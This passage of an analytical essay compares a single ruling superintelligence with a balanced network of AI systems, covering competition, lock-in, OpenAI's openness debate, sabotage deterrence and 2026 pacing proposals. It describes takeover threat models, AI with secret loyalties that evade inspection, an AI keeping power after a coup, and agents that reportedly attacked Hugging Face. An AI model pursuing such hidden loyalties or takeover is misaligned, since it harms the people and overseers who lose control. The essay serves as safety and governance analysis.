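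The post accepts that most people might lose out, because few own much capital, but it doubts that everyone would. The heads of a few governments and companies would have AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though people have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If so, competition is more likely to leave a few people in power than to leave no one in power.

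The same post gives a version of the argument that its author finds more convincing. In it, around twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt the leading companies' systems for customers. Honest advice is available, but most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who see the problem use AI less, so they lose wealth and influence to those who don't see it.

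Ownership also protects people only if someone enforces it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models what happens as AI comes to need people less. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes each unit *s* times as productive in human hands. People therefore need only 1/*s* of the stock to live as well as they did before AI.

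Suppose *s* is 10, so people need a tenth of the resources, and suppose this is also enough to keep them working. Let θ be the fraction of its output that AI could still produce without them. An AI that doesn't care about people can gain by leaving them their tenth only if θ is below 0.9, because above that their help adds less than the resources they use. If θ reaches 1, their help adds nothing, and the AI would leave them a tenth only if they could threaten to destroy more than a tenth of everything it could produce.

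Even when a deal that benefits both sides is possible, people might not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed. If that is less than they had before AI, they might accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that more capable AI will need people less and have less to fear from them. The first part fails if people always find new tasks that AI can't do.

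Property rights might still hold if AI systems relied on them in their own dealings, much as Hanson expects of law. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer summarises Assadi's case as relying on property rights to be a stable way to coordinate. But owners can protect property within their own group and ignore everyone else's, as European settlers did when they respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there.

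Bostrom gives further reasons to doubt that property would be enough. Owners who only want to grow might persuade governments to favour them, and the other owners' values might change over generations. Even if everyone wanted worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each person might leave it to others to pay for them. Governments could tax growth and subsidise better ways of living, but a country that did this alone would fall behind its neighbours, and selection would begin again between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, in his wide sense, could control evolution.

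*How to Count AIs* (2026) reassures readers that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But elections protect people only while the government they elect can enforce its laws and has reason to obey them.

If some AI systems care about people, penalising those that don't could help the caring ones persist. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, so caring ones remain common only while something reliably penalises the others, such as monitors catching them, developers retiring them, or customers leaving. If neglecting people lets a system grow 5% faster each year, a penalty that takes half its wealth has to hit it about one year in ten to cancel the advantage. This is hard to achieve if the systems are good at hiding what they do, but it doesn't require making every AI system care.

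### Whose values would a singleton carry?

A singleton could stop this competition, but it would protect only the values it had. "Friendly to humanity" leaves open who decides what is good for humanity.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) explains how the governing board of an AI project could, by default, end up deciding whose values last. Any project that builds a superintelligence has to decide whose orders or what written constitution the AI will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the board the final say, including when the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If controlling the superintelligence then means controlling the world, the board becomes something like a world government. It could hand power back to everyone else, but that would be its own choice, so a perfectly obedient AI could produce an autocracy.

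Someone might also use AI to take power deliberately, since AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Forethought's summary of 2025 work on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar lists three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution. They could have secret loyalties that no test detects. Or a small group could keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

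The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the army. Inspectors would see a model that followed orders until those orders conflicted with the executive's interests. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring AI to obey the law, and limiting what even senior executives can do with their companies' systems. Supporters of a network recommend much the same checks, and people who expect a singleton also need them if they care who ends up controlling it.

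A coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had been waiting for such a chance, it could keep the power for itself. So a project that is careless about who commands its AI may also make misalignment more dangerous.

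A future ruler wouldn't necessarily have to attack anyone, either. Forethought notes that the Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A company or country with a temporary lead could claim enough of this energy to outgrow everyone else permanently, turning a network into a singleton.

### Lock-in

Human rulers die, and their successors often want something different. An AI that enforced a constitution would not have to die, and it could check its copies against the original. Forethought therefore warns that AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. A ruler with mostly good values could then preserve its errors along with those values. If eighteenth-century rulers had been able to make their values permanent, many would have preserved slavery.

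Forethought proposes that new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. But those countries could all negotiate or leave. An expiry date would restrain a singleton only if the singleton chose to respect it. If someone else still had the power to enforce the date, the ruler would not yet be a singleton.

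A network can also lock in its values. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes a world of many societies with perfect defences. These societies let in no foreign ideas or people, and may not let their own people leave. Such defences would protect terrible societies as well as good ones. With weak defences, one culture might spread everywhere, even if nobody planned it. A network therefore needs borders strong enough to prevent conquest but open enough for people to leave and ideas to spread.

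### Would a singleton hold together?

Wolf Tivy's Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no ruler could preserve its values forever, because its success would change the world until its ideas no longer fit. The essay's example is American liberty, which seemed a clear idea in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous partly because of its own success. It also argues that factions would form. Armies, industries and cities inside a state cooperate against outside enemies, but a singleton has none, so its parts would compete with one another for power.

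To support this, the essay cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, Tarski's theorem on truth and the halting problem. It suggests that the obstacles to a stable rational agent may be "mathematically fundamental".

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could check. If such a system is consistent and covers ordinary arithmetic, there are statements about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. It also can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further. Write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem says that

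if the system can prove "□P implies P", then it can prove P.

A system that could prove "□P implies P" for every statement P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true.

An AI that insists on proof would have difficulty approving a successor. Suppose it will build one only if it can prove that everything the successor does will serve its goals, and the successor takes any action it proves to be good. The AI can't check every future action, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that it can't do this if both use the same axioms. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

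But an AI doesn't have to insist on such a proof. It could rely on very strong evidence, as engineers do, or prove only the properties that matter most. It could also keep its goals in a file and check that each copy is identical, which requires no deep theorem. Engineers can prove how a particular program behaves, as they did with seL4, even though the halting problem means that no program can work out whether every possible program will ever stop. Nor does Tarski's theorem prevent a system like this from keeping a goal, since it says only that the system can't define truth for all of its own statements.

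One of the Palladium essay's examples counts against it. The essay says that these theorems obstruct attempts to design AI agents that cooperate because each can prove the other will. But Löb's theorem is what lets the simple programs that Critch and colleagues studied cooperate in this way. Each program can prove that if there is a proof that both will cooperate, then both will. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both will cooperate.

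The theorems therefore rule out an agent that can prove its own complete reliability. They don't show that an agent must lose its values, how long it could last, or whether factions will form.

Palladium's argument about changing conditions is stronger. A singleton that protects human beings would have to decide whether that includes a copied mind, or a person who does most of their thinking with a machine. No list of rules written in advance could settle every such case. But a value can survive being applied to something new, as the ban on theft did when it came to cover money in electronic accounts. The singleton's designers would have to give it the right goals and also a good way to revise its understanding of those goals without abandoning them.

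Factions are harder to predict. Two data centres with identical goals would have no obvious reason to fight. But if they did different work and learned different things, their goals might drift apart, and the one that took more computing power might grow and leave the other with less. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to control selection among its own members to remain stable. It could regularly compare its parts with the original and correct any that had changed, though this would be harder if the parts doing the checking had changed too.

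Even if every singleton eventually fell apart, that would be little comfort. A hostile one could kill everyone first, and a thousand-year tyranny would still be terrible. When a singleton did break up, its parts would compete, and any surviving human values would face selection. The essay itself predicts that AI will cause human extinction if it becomes powerful enough.

### Comparing the two failures

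*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Competition and a bad ruler could both cause this, in different ways.

| | Competition wears values away | One ruler fixes bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps years to centuries | Perhaps days to months once someone can take control |
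| Warning | Long, but easy to mistake for prosperity | Short, especially if the AI's loyalties are secret |
| Who can correct it | Many parties, if enough of them act together | The ruler, or factions within it |
| Point of no return | When AI neither needs people, fears them nor cares about them | When nobody can remove the ruler or change its mind |

A gradual process leaves more time for correction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins and can use AI to help solve it, so most of the work can wait. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because the companies and governments that benefit from replacing people would also gain the power to block reform. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

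The speed of competition matters because people need time to agree on an effective remedy. If they had a 10% chance of agreeing each year, their chance of succeeding would be about 96% over 30 years but only 41% over five. Competition may leave them only the shorter period because, as Bostrom argues, groups that foresee defeat may not wait for a rival to overtake them before giving up values that put them at a disadvantage. The yearly chance of agreement might also fall as people lost influence.

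A singleton that had good values and could admit mistakes could correct an error everywhere at once without waiting for agreement, while the members of a network might argue about the remedy until it was too late. But if the singleton did not want to change, nobody could make it. People under a bad singleton could not choose to return to competition, whereas people in a competitive world might still be able to create a single authority if they came to want one. That is a good reason to prefer competition at first, provided it is slow enough for people to change course while they still can.

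## What each question recommends, and the courses between them

Long before anyone knows whether one system could rule the world, governments and companies have to decide how many AI projects to support, what to publish and who gets the chips. People who think first about a single ruling system and people who think first about a network should want opposite things on several of these decisions.

### Where the advice conflicts

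If one system is going to rule, each extra project is another chance for someone careless to build it, so it makes sense to gather the best researchers in a single careful project and discourage other projects. Someone who wants a network sees that single project as the most likely source of a ruler, and thinks several independent projects are worth having even if some are less careful.

The two sides also disagree about leads. A careful project can use its lead to work on safety. If it is six months ahead, it can test its system for five extra months and still finish first. Millidge says that expecting a single ruler leads to a strategy of working on alignment while racing, giving up only as much safety as winning requires, and hoping the alignment work is enough. He thinks this is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories. A project seldom knows how close its rivals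 are, so it can easily give up too much safety.

Someone who expects any ruler to be bad should want the leading project to be only slightly ahead. Millidge argues that, on that assumption, even a project that can't win does some good by racing, because a close second leaves the winner less time to turn its lead into control. If no system can get a decisive lead, racing hardly matters, since a company that finishes a few months late only loses some customers.

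A lead can shrink because the followers speed up or because the leader slows down. The gap may end up the same, but faster followers bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time for safety work. Supporters of a network therefore have good reason to prefer a slower leader, although that is harder to arrange because the leader has to agree or be forced.

Computing power raises a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. States could enforce rules about nuclear weapons because few had uranium and inspectors could track it. If the most powerful chips are in a few known places, limits on AI are much easier to enforce, but whoever controls those places has enormous power. Spreading the chips among millions of owners protects against that but makes inspection nearly impossible. A network under enforced rules would need something in between, with several independent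 owners whose data centres inspectors can visit.

The most public conflict is over whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, publishing weights removes the gatekeepers who might stop criminals from using AI for hacking or terrorism. Supporters of publication reply that bad people will get such models anyway, and that good people can use them for defence. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* credits open publication with decades of technical progress and with helping researchers study how models work inside. But it also raises the worry that attackers will gain more than defenders in the long run, because even if engineers can strengthen infrastructure, human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

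Nobody can take published weights back, and publication narrows the lead only if the leader publishes. If only the followers publish, the leader can use their ideas without sharing its own.

### OpenAI's argument for sharing AI widely

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, and its founders made a version of the network argument. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes them as aiming to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." According to Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, Sam Altman, who co-chaired the project with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be available to everyone and should not be "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human." Altman reasoned that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't, and that many AI systems would do the same.

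Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who spends years making sure an AI is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair in Dr. Good's favor. But if Dr. Good's team publishes everything it learns and waits to build the AI until it is safe, Dr. Amoral can use that research to build it first.

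In a passage that the Future of Life Institute reposted, Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to preventing a monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for making a bomb, which in the analogy leaves both hemispheres in ruins within a week.

Altman and Alexander assumed different things about attack and defence. Altman's argument works if a good majority can contain a bad minority, whereas Alexander's works if a single attacker can do irreparable harm or if the first careless builder gets too far ahead to catch.

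Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, privately accepted much of Alexander's point within weeks. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that if AI took off suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He thought openness was right at first, partly because it attracted recruits, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought OpenAI could keep the science to itself.

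OpenAI largely did this. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to pay for computing power, and it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. It sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it, and left GPT-4's size and training method out of its report on the model. In 2025 it published the weights of two smaller models but kept its strongest ones closed. This history doesn't show that the founders' argument was wrong, because secrecy also helped the company commercially.

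Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still hold part of the original view. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." But they no longer rely on wide distribution alone. They also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Millidge's paradox

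Many measures that protect people from a hostile takeover also protect hostile systems from a friendly one, a paradox described in Millidge's essay. For example, to stop a hostile system from growing, a friendly system slightly ahead of it might have to break into its computers and sabotage them. Better security at every laboratory would prevent this, because it keeps out friendly and hostile intruders alike. Such measures therefore push the world towards having many powers, which may be more dangerous than having one.

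Suppose the leader takes over if the defences aren't built, and a network survives if they are. The defences are then worth building if the network is more likely to turn out well than the leader is to be friendly. In the earlier example, the network has five independent systems, each with a 0.7 chance of being trustworthy. If a trustworthy majority is enough, this network is safer than a ruler with a 0.7 chance of being friendly, so the defences help. They don't help if one bad member can ruin everything, because the network is then much less safe than the ruler.

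The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the ruler, because 0.7 is harder for a ruler to reach than for a member of a network. A ruler has to be right about almost everything, while a member only has to protect people when it matters.

Some defences avoid the paradox. A friendly system doesn't need to release a pathogen, so vaccines and air filters hamper only hostile ones. A friendly system might also disarm a rival without breaking into it, by showing governments that the rival was dangerous and persuading them to switch it off. That would work only if many parties had already agreed on rules that let them act together against one. Several proposals set out such rules, and they differ mainly in how much trust they require.

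### A joint international project

Governments could build the first superintelligence together, as the nuclear powers do in the story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. They would not have to cut corners to beat a rival, so they could take as long as they needed to align it. No government could suspend the rules alone, which is what supporters of a network want most.

But a joint project puts everything into one system, so if its goals turned out to be wrong, there would be no independent rival of similar ability to check it. The members would also have to stop the host country from sending soldiers into the data centre and taking over. They could spread the site across several countries, or divide the cryptographic keys so that the system ran only when several governments agreed. A member could still copy the methods and continue the work at home.

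The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. It didn't want to surrender its lead before it trusted the rules, so it would give up its bombs only after inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept rules that kept it in second place. It wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto over penalties, and went on developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

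Governments might find AI easier to limit than nuclear weapons in one way, because each has reason to fear losing control of its own system as well as to fear its rival's. But AI is harder to limit in another way, because a group of programmers is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that won't build AI together might still stop one another from building it alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks dominance through AI endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI threatens everyone if the state loses control. Its rivals therefore deter it by threatening to sabotage the project, either by secretly spoiling its training runs or, at the extreme, by attacking its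 data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms. States would also track chips and guard model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

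The plan has the advantage of needing neither trust nor friendly AI. But MAIM has to stop research before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can see. A decisive improvement in an algorithm may look like ordinary work, and because every leading company already uses AI to improve AI, it is hard to say which project has crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no tidy technical solution.

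Sabotage also has to succeed in time. If a state has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous project, an 80% chance of deciding quickly enough and an 80% chance of doing lasting damage, it stops the project only about half the time. The owner may keep copies of the weights elsewhere and lose only a few weeks. A one-in-two chance of being stopped might not do much to deter a government that believed world domination was within reach.

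The threat may not be believable either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state that did carry out its threat might start the war everyone was trying to avoid.

Another difficulty is that Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights, but quiet sabotage depends on security weaknesses that a rival state can exploit. As security improves, a state that wants to stop a project has to rely more on missiles. MAIM also has Millidge's problem, because a state would have as much reason to sabotage a rival's friendly superintelligence as a hostile one. At best it gives states time, which they would still have to use to agree on something better.

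### The 2026 proposals to pace development

Other proposals rely on law and inspection. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of coordinating a slowdown.

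In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for an actual slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He argued that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that researchers can learn much more from today's models.

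His first step was to let outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly as much access as an employee, as some regulators do in banks. Without them, no company could check that another was keeping a promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

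In November Amodei outlined a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the plan:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
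- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

The waiting period might last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The voluntary wait is much shorter, which fits Amodei's argument for a law, since a company can't hold back very far while its rivals don't.

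*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's proposal, published the same day, would require laboratories to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a very indirect guide to the abilities that matter most for a takeover, such as hacking and deception. The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

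Slower progress would make any lead less valuable. If waiting periods lengthened the doubling time of AI's abilities from one month to three, a company three months ahead would be twice as capable as its rival instead of eight times as capable, and an alliance of rivals could probably contain it.

How a mandatory wait affects the gap between the leading company and its followers depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If every company has to wait after each big improvement to its own model, the gap in months stays about the same. If a company has to wait only when its model is well beyond everyone else's, the leader waits while the followers catch up. Supporters of a network should prefer the second version, while people who trust the leader more than the followers should prefer the first.

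An American law would not slow China, so Amodei would combine it with controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights and secrets. The combination would reduce the value of a lead among American companies while trying to keep the democracies ahead of China. The Chinese government might see that as a slow bid for dominance, which would bring back first-strike instability. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help with accidents but does little about the lead.

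### Would pacing entrench the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that makers of small custom models can't. For example, if compliance cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million in revenue would have to close.

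The strength of Sacks's argument depends on who must comply. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the auditors, so a rule for frontier models alone would spare most small companies. But VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of safeguards. A rule that exempted those models would leave that risk unaddressed, but extending it to them would burden small companies and so prove Sacks largely right.

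Sacks would rather let companies slow themselves down if they want to. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks liability for harmful products should keep AI in check, rather than a system of official approval. Liability would encourage care about ordinary harms, but it would do much less about a takeover, because nobody could sue afterwards.

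Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's role but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and argues that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow, and Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

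Supporters of a network should worry most about entrenchment. Licences and audits could fix the number of serious competitors at three or four, and a government could use the power to block training runs to favour one company or prepare an AI-enabled coup. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts and several independent testing bodies would also help. Still, three or four companies under common rules are much closer to a network than one company that wins because nobody slowed it down.

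### Work that both sides should want

Alignment research is useful whether we expect a single ruler or a network, because everything will depend on the ruler's goals in the first case, and safety will depend on how many members are trustworthy in the second. In the example of five independent systems, raising each one's chance of being trustworthy from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the network's chance of being safe from 0.84 to 0.99 if a majority must be trustworthy, and from 0.17 to 0.59 if all five must be. Research that only makes AI more obedient is less clearly useful in either case, because it also helps anyone who wants to use an obedient AI to seize power.

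Strong computer security keeps a careless rival from stealing a careful leader's model weights. It also makes it harder for any leader to cripple the others and for an AI to escape from its developers. The two sides may disagree about how well to protect a project they consider hostile, but nobody can weaken the world's software only for hostile projects.

Outside testing can show whether the most advanced system is safe to develop further. It also shows rivals and governments who is ahead and whether everyone is following the rules, and the members of any coalition or treaty need that information to know when to act. Testers who move between companies might leak secrets, which gives each company some reason to resist them, but the better response is to set careful rules for their access.

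Defences against pathogens also belong here. They deprive a hostile first system of a weapon and strengthen a network in the field where one bad member could do the most damage.

### Does either question deserve to be called central?

A question would be central if people should put it first whatever they believed about the lead. The table compares the two strategies in two possible worlds.

| | Work mainly on the first system's goals | Work mainly on a balanced network |
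|---|---|---|
| One system can get a decisive lead | Good if alignment succeeds, and probably beyond repair if it fails | The network survives only if the winner happens to tolerate it |
| No system can get a decisive lead | Members may be trustworthy, but the rules between them are weak | Good if enough members are trustworthy and people keep some power |

Relying on institutions that one system can override is the worse mistake, because nobody could correct it. If power stays balanced, people who neglected institutions might still have time to build them. This favours work on the first system's goals. But people can also affect whether power stays balanced. Work that keeps leads small makes balance more likely, while a race to build a friendly ruler makes it less likely.

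Diminishing returns are another reason not to put all the effort into one question. In the earlier example, putting it all into the ruler's goals gained two percentage points, and putting it all into institutions gained 0.8. Suppose that four times the effort brings only twice the benefit. The best division would then put about 86% of the effort into goals and 14% into institutions, and would gain about 2.15 points. If both outcomes were equally likely and both kinds of work equally effective, an even split would gain about 41% more than putting everything into either one.

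So neither question deserves to be called central on present evidence. Alignment research may well deserve the largest share of effort, but that is because it is necessary whether one superintelligence rules or many form a network. The best division of effort could also change quickly if companies fully automate AI research.

Dividing the effort works for research but not for policies with opposite aims. Splitting it between widening the lead and narrowing it would achieve nothing. For such policies, it makes more sense to look for options that do tolerably well in both worlds, such as slowing the leader instead of speeding up the followers. A government could also require companies to keep their most dangerous weights closed but let independent researchers study them. This would hurt supporters of a network less than complete secrecy would, and a careful leader less than publishing the weights.
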